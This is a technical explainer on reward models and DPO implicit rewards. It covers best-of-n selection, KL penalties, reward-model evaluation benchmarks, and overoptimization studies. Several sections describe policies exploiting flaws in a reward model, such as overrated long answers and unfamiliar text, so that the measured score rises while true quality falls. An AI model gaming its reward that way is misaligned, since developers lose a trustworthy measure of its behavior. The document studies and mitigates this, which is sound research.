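*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward can check answers perfectly while its policy remains almost unable to produce them. The team, which also traced the trouble implicit rewards have with paraphrases to individual tokens, therefore rejects the part of this account that says implicit rewards are at a disadvantage if checking is easier than producing. That argument relies on the fact that raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write it.

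Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt. An implicit reward can rate every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one even though its policy satisfies

$$\pi(C(x)\mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x)\mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

We can construct such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reference policy gives a correct answer one time in a billion, $\beta$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 2, the new policy gives a correct answer about 7 times in a billion. Its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but an answer sampled from it would almost certainly be wrong.

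They tested this with the graph puzzle mentioned earlier, which asks for a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. The team trained explicit and implicit rewards from a language model with 1 billion parameters. Each prompt described a network that had at least one such route, and each comparison paired a valid route with an invalid one. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, and the explicit reward ranked 98.0% correctly. But the implicit reward's policy produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

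This refutes the claim that implicit rewards rank answers less accurately because the same model must also learn to write good ones. Swamy and colleagues used that claim to explain why their implicit rewards fitted held-out comparisons worse. It does not refute their claim about policies, since DPO may still write worse answers than the two-stage method because good behavior takes more data to learn than good judgment. Razin and colleagues accept that possibility and suggest another cause, that DPO's policy depends too heavily on the exact words in its training answers.

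The test doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have done better on Hamiltonian cycles. The policy in the proof is the one that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty when correct answers earn $\delta$ more reward than incorrect ones. A two-stage pipeline with the same $\beta$ and reward would therefore have the same optimal policy. On-policy training also can reinforce a valid route only if the policy sometimes generates one.

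### How many comparisons each route needs

The theorem doesn't establish how many comparisons DPO would need to find such a policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which DPO needs more data than reward modeling. Answers consist of two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features that describe it. The paper measures error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between two compared answers. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, this error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$ for the best explicit reward, but no faster than $d/n$ for DPO.

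With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, $k \log d$ is about 345. If we ignore the constants the formulas omit, DPO needs about three times as many comparisons. This is because the probability of the first token has to reflect what may follow it, and the value of what follows depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities. A reward that depends on 50 features can therefore require a policy that depends on all 1,000.

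Achieving the $k \log d / n$ rate requires a search for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. In the example, this guarantee is worse than ordinary DPO's $d/n$ rate once there are more than about 2,900 comparisons, but the lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, or a million comparisons. Razin and colleagues also object that the construction uses unusual models and a learning method chosen to suit the true reward.

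Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the method to the task, but they expect the pattern to hold more widely. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), they trained explicit and implicit rewards on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of answers from a safety dataset. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward outperformed the implicit one at judging both which answer was better and which was safer.

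### When a model is too limited

Even unlimited data won't make the two methods perform equally well if one of the models can't represent what it has to learn. Shi and colleagues work out which method performs better in each case, measuring performance by true reward minus the KL penalty.

Suppose a model can either check its work before answering or answer at once, and the reference policy does each half the time. On 60% of questions, checking lowers the true reward by 1, and on the other 40% it raises the reward by 5. With $\beta = 1$, the model would ideally check its work on 27% of the first kind of question and 99% of the second. But a limited policy or reward model may be unable to tell the two kinds apart. The table shows how often each method's policy would check its work.

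| | Reward model can tell the questions apart | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can tell the questions apart** | Both methods: 27% and 99% | DPO: 27% and 99%; two-stage: 56% on all questions |
| **Policy can't** | DPO: 56% on all questions; two-stage: 80% on all questions | Both methods: 56% on all questions |

The bottom left cell shows how a reward model can help. DPO fits the single habit that best predicts people's choices. People prefer checking 27% of the time on one kind of question and 99% on the other, which averages to 56% over all questions. The two-stage method first learns that checking lowers value by 1 on some questions and raises it by 5 on others, an average gain of 1.4, and then chooses the best single habit for that average. It reaches a net value of 0.93, against 0.78 for DPO and 1.50 for the ideal policy. The reward model can learn the sizes of these differences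 because Bradley-Terry judges agree more often when the difference is larger.

Online DPO with a perfect judge would still check 56% of the time in this example, because fresh answers would only repeat the same comparison. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that fresh answers don't always close the gap when the policy is the limited model.

A limited reward model reverses the advantage. In the top right cell, it fails to separate the two kinds of question, and a capable policy learns the resulting reward. When both models are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, as in the theorem of Swamy and colleagues. Online DPO can then beat both if there are more than two possible answers, because it uses its limited capacity to fit comparisons between answers the current policy is likely to give.

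Experiments with GPT-2 Large followed this pattern. With half of the policy's layers frozen, the two-stage method did better than online DPO when the two-stage method had the true reward. Online DPO did better when the policy could train fully but the reward model couldn't. It also did better when both the policy and the reward model were restricted, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy.

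Shi and colleagues think real policies are more likely to be too limited than reward models of the same size, because a policy has to account for every possible continuation. They also attribute DPO's win in the sentiment test by Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward in that test.

### Fresh answers without a stored reward

Several comparisons of DPO and PPO in 2024 also favored on-policy training. As Shi and colleagues recount, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on safety and programming tasks when it had an accurate reward signal. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO did better when the reward model was good. Tajwar and colleagues argued that fresh answers help most when the highest-scoring answers lie outside the original comparisons. But ordinary DPO and PPO differ in their training answers, loss and source of labels, so these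 comparisons can't show how much a separate reward model contributes.

Online DPO with a live judge offers a cleaner test because it uses fresh answers from the policy without training a reward model. The policy writes two answers, a person or an AI system compares them, and DPO trains on the result.

Swamy and colleagues ran something close to this test when they narrowed their training data. The smaller imitation-trained model wrote two summaries of each post, GPT-4o picked the better one, and DPO trained on its choices. This single round of online DPO, with GPT-4o judging directly, reached a win rate of 56.8%. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4o's choices and used it to label the imitation-trained model's summaries instead. The resulting policy reached 58.8%, so using a separate reward model made little difference in the first round.

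DPO on the human comparisons reached only 49.7%. Fresh answers may explain some of the difference, but GPT-4o also graded the final summaries, which gave an advantage to policies trained on GPT-4o's choices.

In a second round, the DPO policy wrote new summaries and the reward model labeled them, which raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. The experiment doesn't include a run in which GPT-4o labels the new summaries directly, the one comparison that would isolate the effect of the stored reward. If a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels also reached about 65%, the reward model's contribution would have been to save roughly 93,000 judgments, or about $11,000 at the earlier price of 12 cents each.

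In the word-list task of Singhal and colleagues, a reward model cut the number of new trusted judgments needed from 300 to 100. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from needing fewer labels.

The puzzle about lost information disappears when the training signal has a source beyond the original comparisons. A program that checks the final answer to a math problem, as in PRIME, adds new information about each answer. So does a language model used as a judge, because it applies its own knowledge, whether it is given a general instruction or a rubric (a written list of criteria). In both cases, the policy can learn things from its new answers that DPO couldn't have learned from the original comparisons.

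Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning, as evidence that such training is valuable. But where a program can check the answers, a developer can train on-policy without learning a reward from preferences, so the success of reasoning models is limited evidence about learned reward models. A learned reward is more useful for summaries, advice and other answers that no program can check, especially when there are too many for a trusted judge to compare.

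## What does a reward model add when the system is choosing its answer?

A reward model lets developers improve a system's answers without retraining it. The system writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This works well with a modest number of answers, but as the number grows, the system more often picks one that the reward model scores too highly, and true quality can eventually fall. Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid this problem, because DPO policies also get worse when they are optimized too much.

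### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the policy samples $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so developers can use the method on a model they reach only through an API. If they replace the reward model, the new one takes effect with the next prompt.

In the earlier three-answer example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The program returns C whenever C appears among the draws.

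| Answers drawn | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 |

Training with $\beta = 1$ raised the average reward to 1.35. Drawing four answers gives a higher average reward without training, but moves further from the reference policy.

A short formula gives the size of that move. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. The program returns that answer only if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers the program returns. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/n$, which gives

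$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. With only three possible answers, ties are common, and the true value at $n = 4$ is 0.56, while the formula gives 0.64.

Doubling $n$ doubles the amount of text the policy generates but adds less than 0.7 to the KL divergence. The policy also has to generate this extra text for every question, whereas developers train it only once.

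In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) measured how much an explicit reward helps in choosing among 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They learned the reward, based on eight readable features of an answer, from examples that GPT-5.1 had written for adults and for children. On 800 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the selected answer with one of the others picked at random. The selected answer won 383 times, lost 275 times and tied 142 times, so it won 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

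The same reward was much better at distinguishing between the two models. Given one answer from each, it scored GPT-5.1's higher about 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Answers from a single model are more alike, which makes choosing among them harder, and Wiliński and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS's answers were too similar for selection to help much.

### Which scorer should choose?

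Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, so neither the constant missing from an implicit reward nor the scale of the rewards matters. If the three answers had rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, best-of-n would make the same choices, while training with $\beta = 1$ would raise C's probability only from 0.200 to 0.203. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-n, even though it can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

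The options need different amounts of computing. The table gives estimates for choosing from 16 answers, where 1 is the computing needed to write a single answer. The estimates include only the tokens in the answers and are based on the assumption that a model does as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one.

| Scorer | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Explicit reward model, same size as the policy | 32 |
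| Explicit reward model, a tenth of the size | 17.6 |
| DPO policy scoring its own answers | 32 |
| DPO policy scoring another model's answers | 48 |
| Majority vote | 16 |
| AI judge of the same size, comparing pairs | 46 |

An implicit reward needs two language models, the DPO policy and its reference. When the policy scores its own answers, the probabilities computed during generation can be saved, so only the reference has to process the answers. When the answers come from another model, both have to process them. An explicit reward model needs only one pass and can be much smaller than the policy, as in the summarization experiments by Swamy and colleagues. Scoring usually takes less time than the table suggests, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel but has to generate them one by one.

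Using a DPO policy's implicit reward to select among its own answers can also amplify the policy's errors. The policy has already raised the probability of answers with a high implicit reward, so selection pushes it further in the same direction, much as training with a smaller $\beta$ would. If the implicit reward overrates long answers, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, selection will make the policy's answers even longer. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons may share some of these errors but might correct others. It also tends to be more accurate on unfamiliar chat answers, although accuracy on pairs only indirectly indicates how well a scorer picks one answer out of 16.

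Majority voting needs no scorer. The program returns the answer that the policy gives most often, which works for a math problem with a single final number but not for an essay, since no two essays are the same. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the policy gives the right number 30% of the time and one particular wrong number 40% of the time. Drawing more answers makes the program more likely to return the wrong number, even though a sample of 16 answers includes the right one 99.7% of the time. A scorer that can identify correct solutions could select the right number from that sample.

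An AI judge can apply instructions that the developer has just written, without being trained on comparisons. Finding the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, and an early mistake can permanently eliminate a good answer. The judge may also be less accurate than a trained reward model, as it was in the earlier tests by Dong and colleagues.

### Scoring an answer while the policy writes it

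Best-of-n wastes effort on answers that go wrong in the first sentence. Reward-guided decoding instead changes the policy's choice of each token as it writes:

$$p(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token, and $Q(s,a)$ estimates how good the finished answer will be if the policy adds that token. The weights stay the same, as in best-of-n.

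$Q$ is hard to obtain. An explicit reward model learns from finished answers, so its score for a partial answer may be unreliable. An answer that begins with "It depends" might go on to explain the choice clearly or avoid the question. The method can also be slow. Scoring 20 possible tokens at each of 500 steps requires 10,000 scores for one answer, compared with 16 for best-of-16. Wiliński and colleagues mention several methods that use lightweight scorers for selection or decoding, including Q-Probe and Value Augmented Sampling.

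An implicit reward has an advantage here because it is a sum of log ratios for individual tokens. A developer could take a small DPO model and its reference, compute the log ratio for every possible next token, and add these ratios to the logits of a larger model with the same vocabulary. This means running two extra small models at each step, but not scoring each candidate token separately.

### How far can developers push the score?

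All these methods look for answers that the reward model scores highly. To find out when this stops helping, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and used the large one to measure the true reward of the policy's answers.

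In both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, the true reward rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model and its training data. Each $b$ measures how quickly optimization starts to backfire, and it fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably inaccurate very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

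The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d = a/2b$, where the curve's height is $a^2/4b$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the true reward peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. The program reaches that point by choosing from about 147 answers.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
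| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, drawing 16 answers achieves 90% of the best possible gain, while drawing 60,000 takes almost 4,000 times as much computation and gives a worse result.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$. If $a' = 0.6$ and $b' = 0.24$, the peak is at $d = 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain in true reward there is 1.08. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers and to make them worse, and it reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be past the peak for best-of-n but short of it for reinforcement learning.

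Individual questions don't follow the curves so closely. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a reward model with only 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a true reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked a confused answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but which had a true reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a true reward of 0.55.

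### Why the true reward falls

When scores contain random errors, high-scoring answers tend to be worse than their scores indicate. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be, on average, only 1 point better than a typical answer, because error accounts for the other point. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so random errors alone wouldn't make the true reward fall.

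Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. A reward model's average error can also hide a pattern of errors that makes best-of-n choose very badly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which, for some samples, best-of-n returns the answer with the lowest true reward, so a random choice would do better.

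Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but with diminishing returns. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than guessing. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for reward models trained on 1,000 to 4,000 examples. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward from best-of-n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

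Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better.

### Direct methods have the same problem

DPO has no separate score for the policy to exploit, but its policies also get worse with too much optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 Turbo judged the summaries.

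For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL penalty, the best policies often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The team ran each setting only once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the small differences between settings.

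The causes may differ. In reinforcement learning, the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. In DPO, the comparisons leave the probability of most answers undetermined, as with answer C in the earlier example. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme case with three possible answers and two labels. One label prefers the first answer to the second, and the other prefers the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two answers minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody judged.

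The usual training measurements don't reveal the decline either. Within each model size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Correcting for answer length changed which policies did best but didn't stop the decline.

A weak penalty isn't always harmful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) describes online DPO with labels from a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgment as text. True quality was highest at the smallest $\beta$ tested. In the runs with recorded KL values, the peak Elo rating was 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$. The best $\beta$ might be smaller still, and the results don't show how far the policy can safely move. They suggest that a $\beta$ small enough to ruin a policy trained on old comparisons may suit one trained on fresh answers.

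### When PPO did worse than DPO

Over-optimization can cancel the advantage of on-policy training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller ones for training. DPO's answers beat those of plain PPO 62% of the time. But this PPO had no KL penalty, so the result shows the danger of unrestrained optimization more than a general weakness of PPO.

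Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) tries to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge. BSPO also trains the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data. If the policy writes a token that the reward model gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, BSPO assigns a very low value to the text from that point on. Other tokens keep their normal values, so the policy can move far from where it started as long as it uses language that resembles the training data.

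In three runs, the reward model ranked 58% to 62% of pairs correctly when the policy's answers contained such unlikely tokens, and 72% to 76% when they didn't. DPO won only 26% of its comparisons against BSPO. Adding an imitation loss to DPO raised that to 30%.

Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a synthetic true reward. They trained a reward model on a public dataset, and GPT-4o compared the policies at several points in training. The table gives their Elo ratings.

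| Method | Start | 79 steps | 158 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1178 | 1182 | 1164 |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 1178 | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1178 | 1225 | 1254 |

Taking the lowest score helps when one reward model overrates an answer and another doesn't. It fails when they all make the same mistake.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling* adds a minimum Bayes risk term to the reward score used in best-of-n. The term favors answers similar to the others in the sample, so the system is less likely to choose an unusual answer that the reward model scored too highly.

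Developers can also collect new judgments and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b'd\log k$ to the true reward. With the earlier illustrative values, four rounds would add about 1.5 to a peak of 1.08. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes the constants stay the same in every round and the curve still holds over short distances. Retraining wouldn't remove the loss from random errors.

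### Watching and capping the score

An explicit reward model gives developers a score they can track throughout training, but the score can rise without the answers improving. In the GPT-4o test, it rose for all three methods, including PPO, whose answers ended up slightly worse than at the start. Developers need occasional judgments from people or a stronger model to see when a higher score no longer means better answers. DPO developers can use the same checks, and they can also monitor the KL divergence and the implicit reward.

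With an explicit score, developers can set a limit once they know roughly where answers start getting worse. Dai and colleagues tested a method called constrained PPO. They ran ordinary PPO several times, found the score at which the true reward began to fall, and trained a new policy to stay near that score. The score did stay near the limit, but the true reward kept changing, because policies with the same score can give answers of very different quality. A limit can therefore keep training from pushing the score ever higher, but it can't guarantee that the answers remain good.

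Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't produce a higher true reward than early stopping at the same KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Best-of-n is easier to limit because the developer can change $n$ without changing the policy. If 1,000 answers turn out to be too many, the developer can draw 16 for the next question. A developer who has optimized a DPO policy too far has to go back to an earlier checkpoint or train it again.

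## Can a reward model measure how good other policies are?

An explicit reward model can rank other policies fairly well, as long as none of them trained on its scores. The implicit reward of a DPO policy can't show whether that policy's training went well, because every policy is optimal under its own implicit reward. Developers can freeze an implicit reward and use it to rank other policies, but it will probably be less reliable than an explicit one when those policies word their answers differently.

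### What a yardstick needs

To measure a policy, a developer has it answer a set of prompts, scores the answers and takes the average:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Comparing two policies this way only makes sense if the reward stays fixed. Christiano and colleagues kept retraining their reward model while the robot learned, so a rising score could mean that the robot had improved or that the model was giving higher scores to the same behavior.

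Both policies also have to answer the same prompts, because the unknown constant in each prompt's reward cancels only if both answer that prompt equally often.

Finally, the reward must be independent of the policies being compared. If only one of them trained on the reward, the comparison favors that policy whether or not its answers are better. An implicit reward is even less independent, because it is a function of one policy's own probabilities.

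### Why a policy can't grade itself

In the ideal case, this dependence does no harm. The table uses the three-answer example again, with $\beta = 1$ and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and adds a policy whose training went wrong. The last three columns give each policy's average score under the explicit reward and under the implicit rewards of the two trained policies.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Explicit reward | Implicit reward of the well-trained policy | Implicit reward of the badly trained policy |
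|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.33 | −0.09 |
| Well trained | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| Badly trained | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.63 | 0.09 |

The explicit reward scores the well-trained policy 0.65 above the reference, and so does that policy's implicit reward. Both score the badly trained policy lowest. But the badly trained policy's own implicit reward scores that policy highest, even though its answers are worse than the reference's.

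This happens with any policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy of any quality, with implicit reward $\hat r = \beta \log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Under the KL penalty, the best policy for this reward has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which equals $\hat\pi$. So $\hat\pi$ is exactly the optimum. Its average score on its own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0,$$

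while the reference's average is $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \hat\pi)$, which is never above zero. Any change to the policy therefore counts as an improvement, and larger changes generally count as larger improvements.

An explicit reward can help a developer find out what went wrong. The badly trained policy scores 0.40, below the reference's 0.70, so the optimizer must have failed to increase the reward. If people disliked a policy that scored 1.35, the reward would be at fault. Nobody knows the highest achievable score for a real language model, but a developer can compare the trained policy with best-of-16 answers from the reference. If those answers score much higher at a similar KL divergence, training probably could have raised the policy's score further.

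Developers who use DPO can still test the implicit reward on held-out comparisons. Low accuracy would show that the policy hadn't learned people's preferences, but not whether the data or the training caused the failure.

### Using a frozen implicit reward on other policies

The circularity disappears once a developer freezes $\hat r$ and uses it to compare only policies other than $\hat\pi$. Those policies can score higher than $\hat\pi$. For example, a policy that always answered C would average 0.97 under the well-trained policy's implicit reward, while the well-trained policy would average 0.32.

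The developer should leave out the KL penalty, though. With the penalty included, the score of any policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

which measures only how closely $\pi$ resembles $\hat\pi$. That is useful if $\hat\pi$ is the right policy to imitate, but not for finding a better one.

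Freezing also doesn't make the implicit reward more accurate. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards rely heavily on the exact words of an answer, and a policy from another company is likely to choose different words. Chen and colleagues found that implicit rewards also have a length bias, which would favor policies that write more. But when Singhal and colleagues used a separate DPO model to label another policy's answers, it worked about as well as an explicit reward model. A frozen implicit reward may therefore be adequate when the policies are closely related.

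### How well explicit reward models rank policies

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *JuStRank*. They collected 63 AI systems' answers to 500 difficult prompts, then had the answers scored by eight reward models and by ten general language models, each prompted in four different ways. They compared the resulting rankings of the systems with one based on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

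Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82. The best language model, with 72 billion, reached 0.83, and one with 405 billion reached 0.81. A tau of 0.82 means that the scorer put about 91% of the 1,953 pairs of systems in the right order. These figures slightly overstate agreement because they use whichever way of combining scores worked best for each scorer. The 63 systems also covered a wide range of quality, and today's leading models are probably harder to tell apart.

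A scorer can be accurate on individual answers and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose people prefer policy X to policy Y on 55% of prompts. One scorer makes mistakes on 30% of comparisons, at random. It will score X's answer higher on $0.55 \times 0.7 + 0.45 \times 0.3 = 52\%$ of prompts, so it will rank the policies correctly given a few thousand prompts. Another scorer makes mistakes on only 10% of comparisons, but every mistake favors Y. It will score X's answer higher on 45% of prompts and rank the policies wrongly, however many prompts the developer adds.

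Gera and colleagues therefore want scorers whose errors are spread evenly across systems. Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so they are unlikely to meet this requirement when only some of the systems resemble the models that wrote their training answers.

Length is another common source of bias. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 chatbots. A baseline that picked the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than the 59.3% for an Nvidia reward model with 340 billion parameters. When the shorter answer had won, the baseline agreed with only 6% of the votes and the Nvidia model with 63%. Some other reward models agreed with less than 40% of these votes. A good reward model would also do somewhat worse on them, because length is often a sign of quality,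 but scores well below 50% suggest that these models rely too much on length.

### Ranking policies and training them are different jobs

A reward model that ranks policies well isn't necessarily good to train on. Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers ran DPO on pairs made from the highest-scoring answer and one chosen at random. People then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models with one another and with three untrained baselines.

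The table shows how often each reward model agreed with individual votes in the earlier dataset, how well its ranking of the 20 chatbots matched the human ranking, and the Arena rating of the model trained with it. Llama 3.1 8B was rated 1178 without this training.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Rank correlation | Rating of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
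| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues found almost no relationship between a reward model's rank correlation and the rating of the model trained with it. Skywork 27B ranked the chatbots most accurately of the nine reward models, but the model trained with it was no better than the original. OffsetBias ranked them least accurately, yet the model trained with it improved. Agreement with individual votes was the best predictor, and their measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the final ratings.

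The researchers suggest that the difference comes from averaging. A ranking of chatbots averages over hundreds of votes, so random errors mostly cancel, but DPO trains on labels for individual pairs. A reward model's score on its worst subject also predicted the results better than its average score did, perhaps because the policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model. These correlations are rough because the experiment used only nine reward models and one base model. Only the top four trained models were clearly better than the base model.

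Scores on RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, correlated negatively with the final ratings, possibly because developers had begun to tune their reward models to the test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original.

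Malik and colleagues then checked whether the new scores predicted anything useful. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one policy, and the benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They also used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models. The benchmark helped identify the poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

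Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies when the two came from different starting models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of using the finished reward model. For evaluation, a reward model built from a different starting model may be better, because one that shares a starting model with a policy it scores is less independent.

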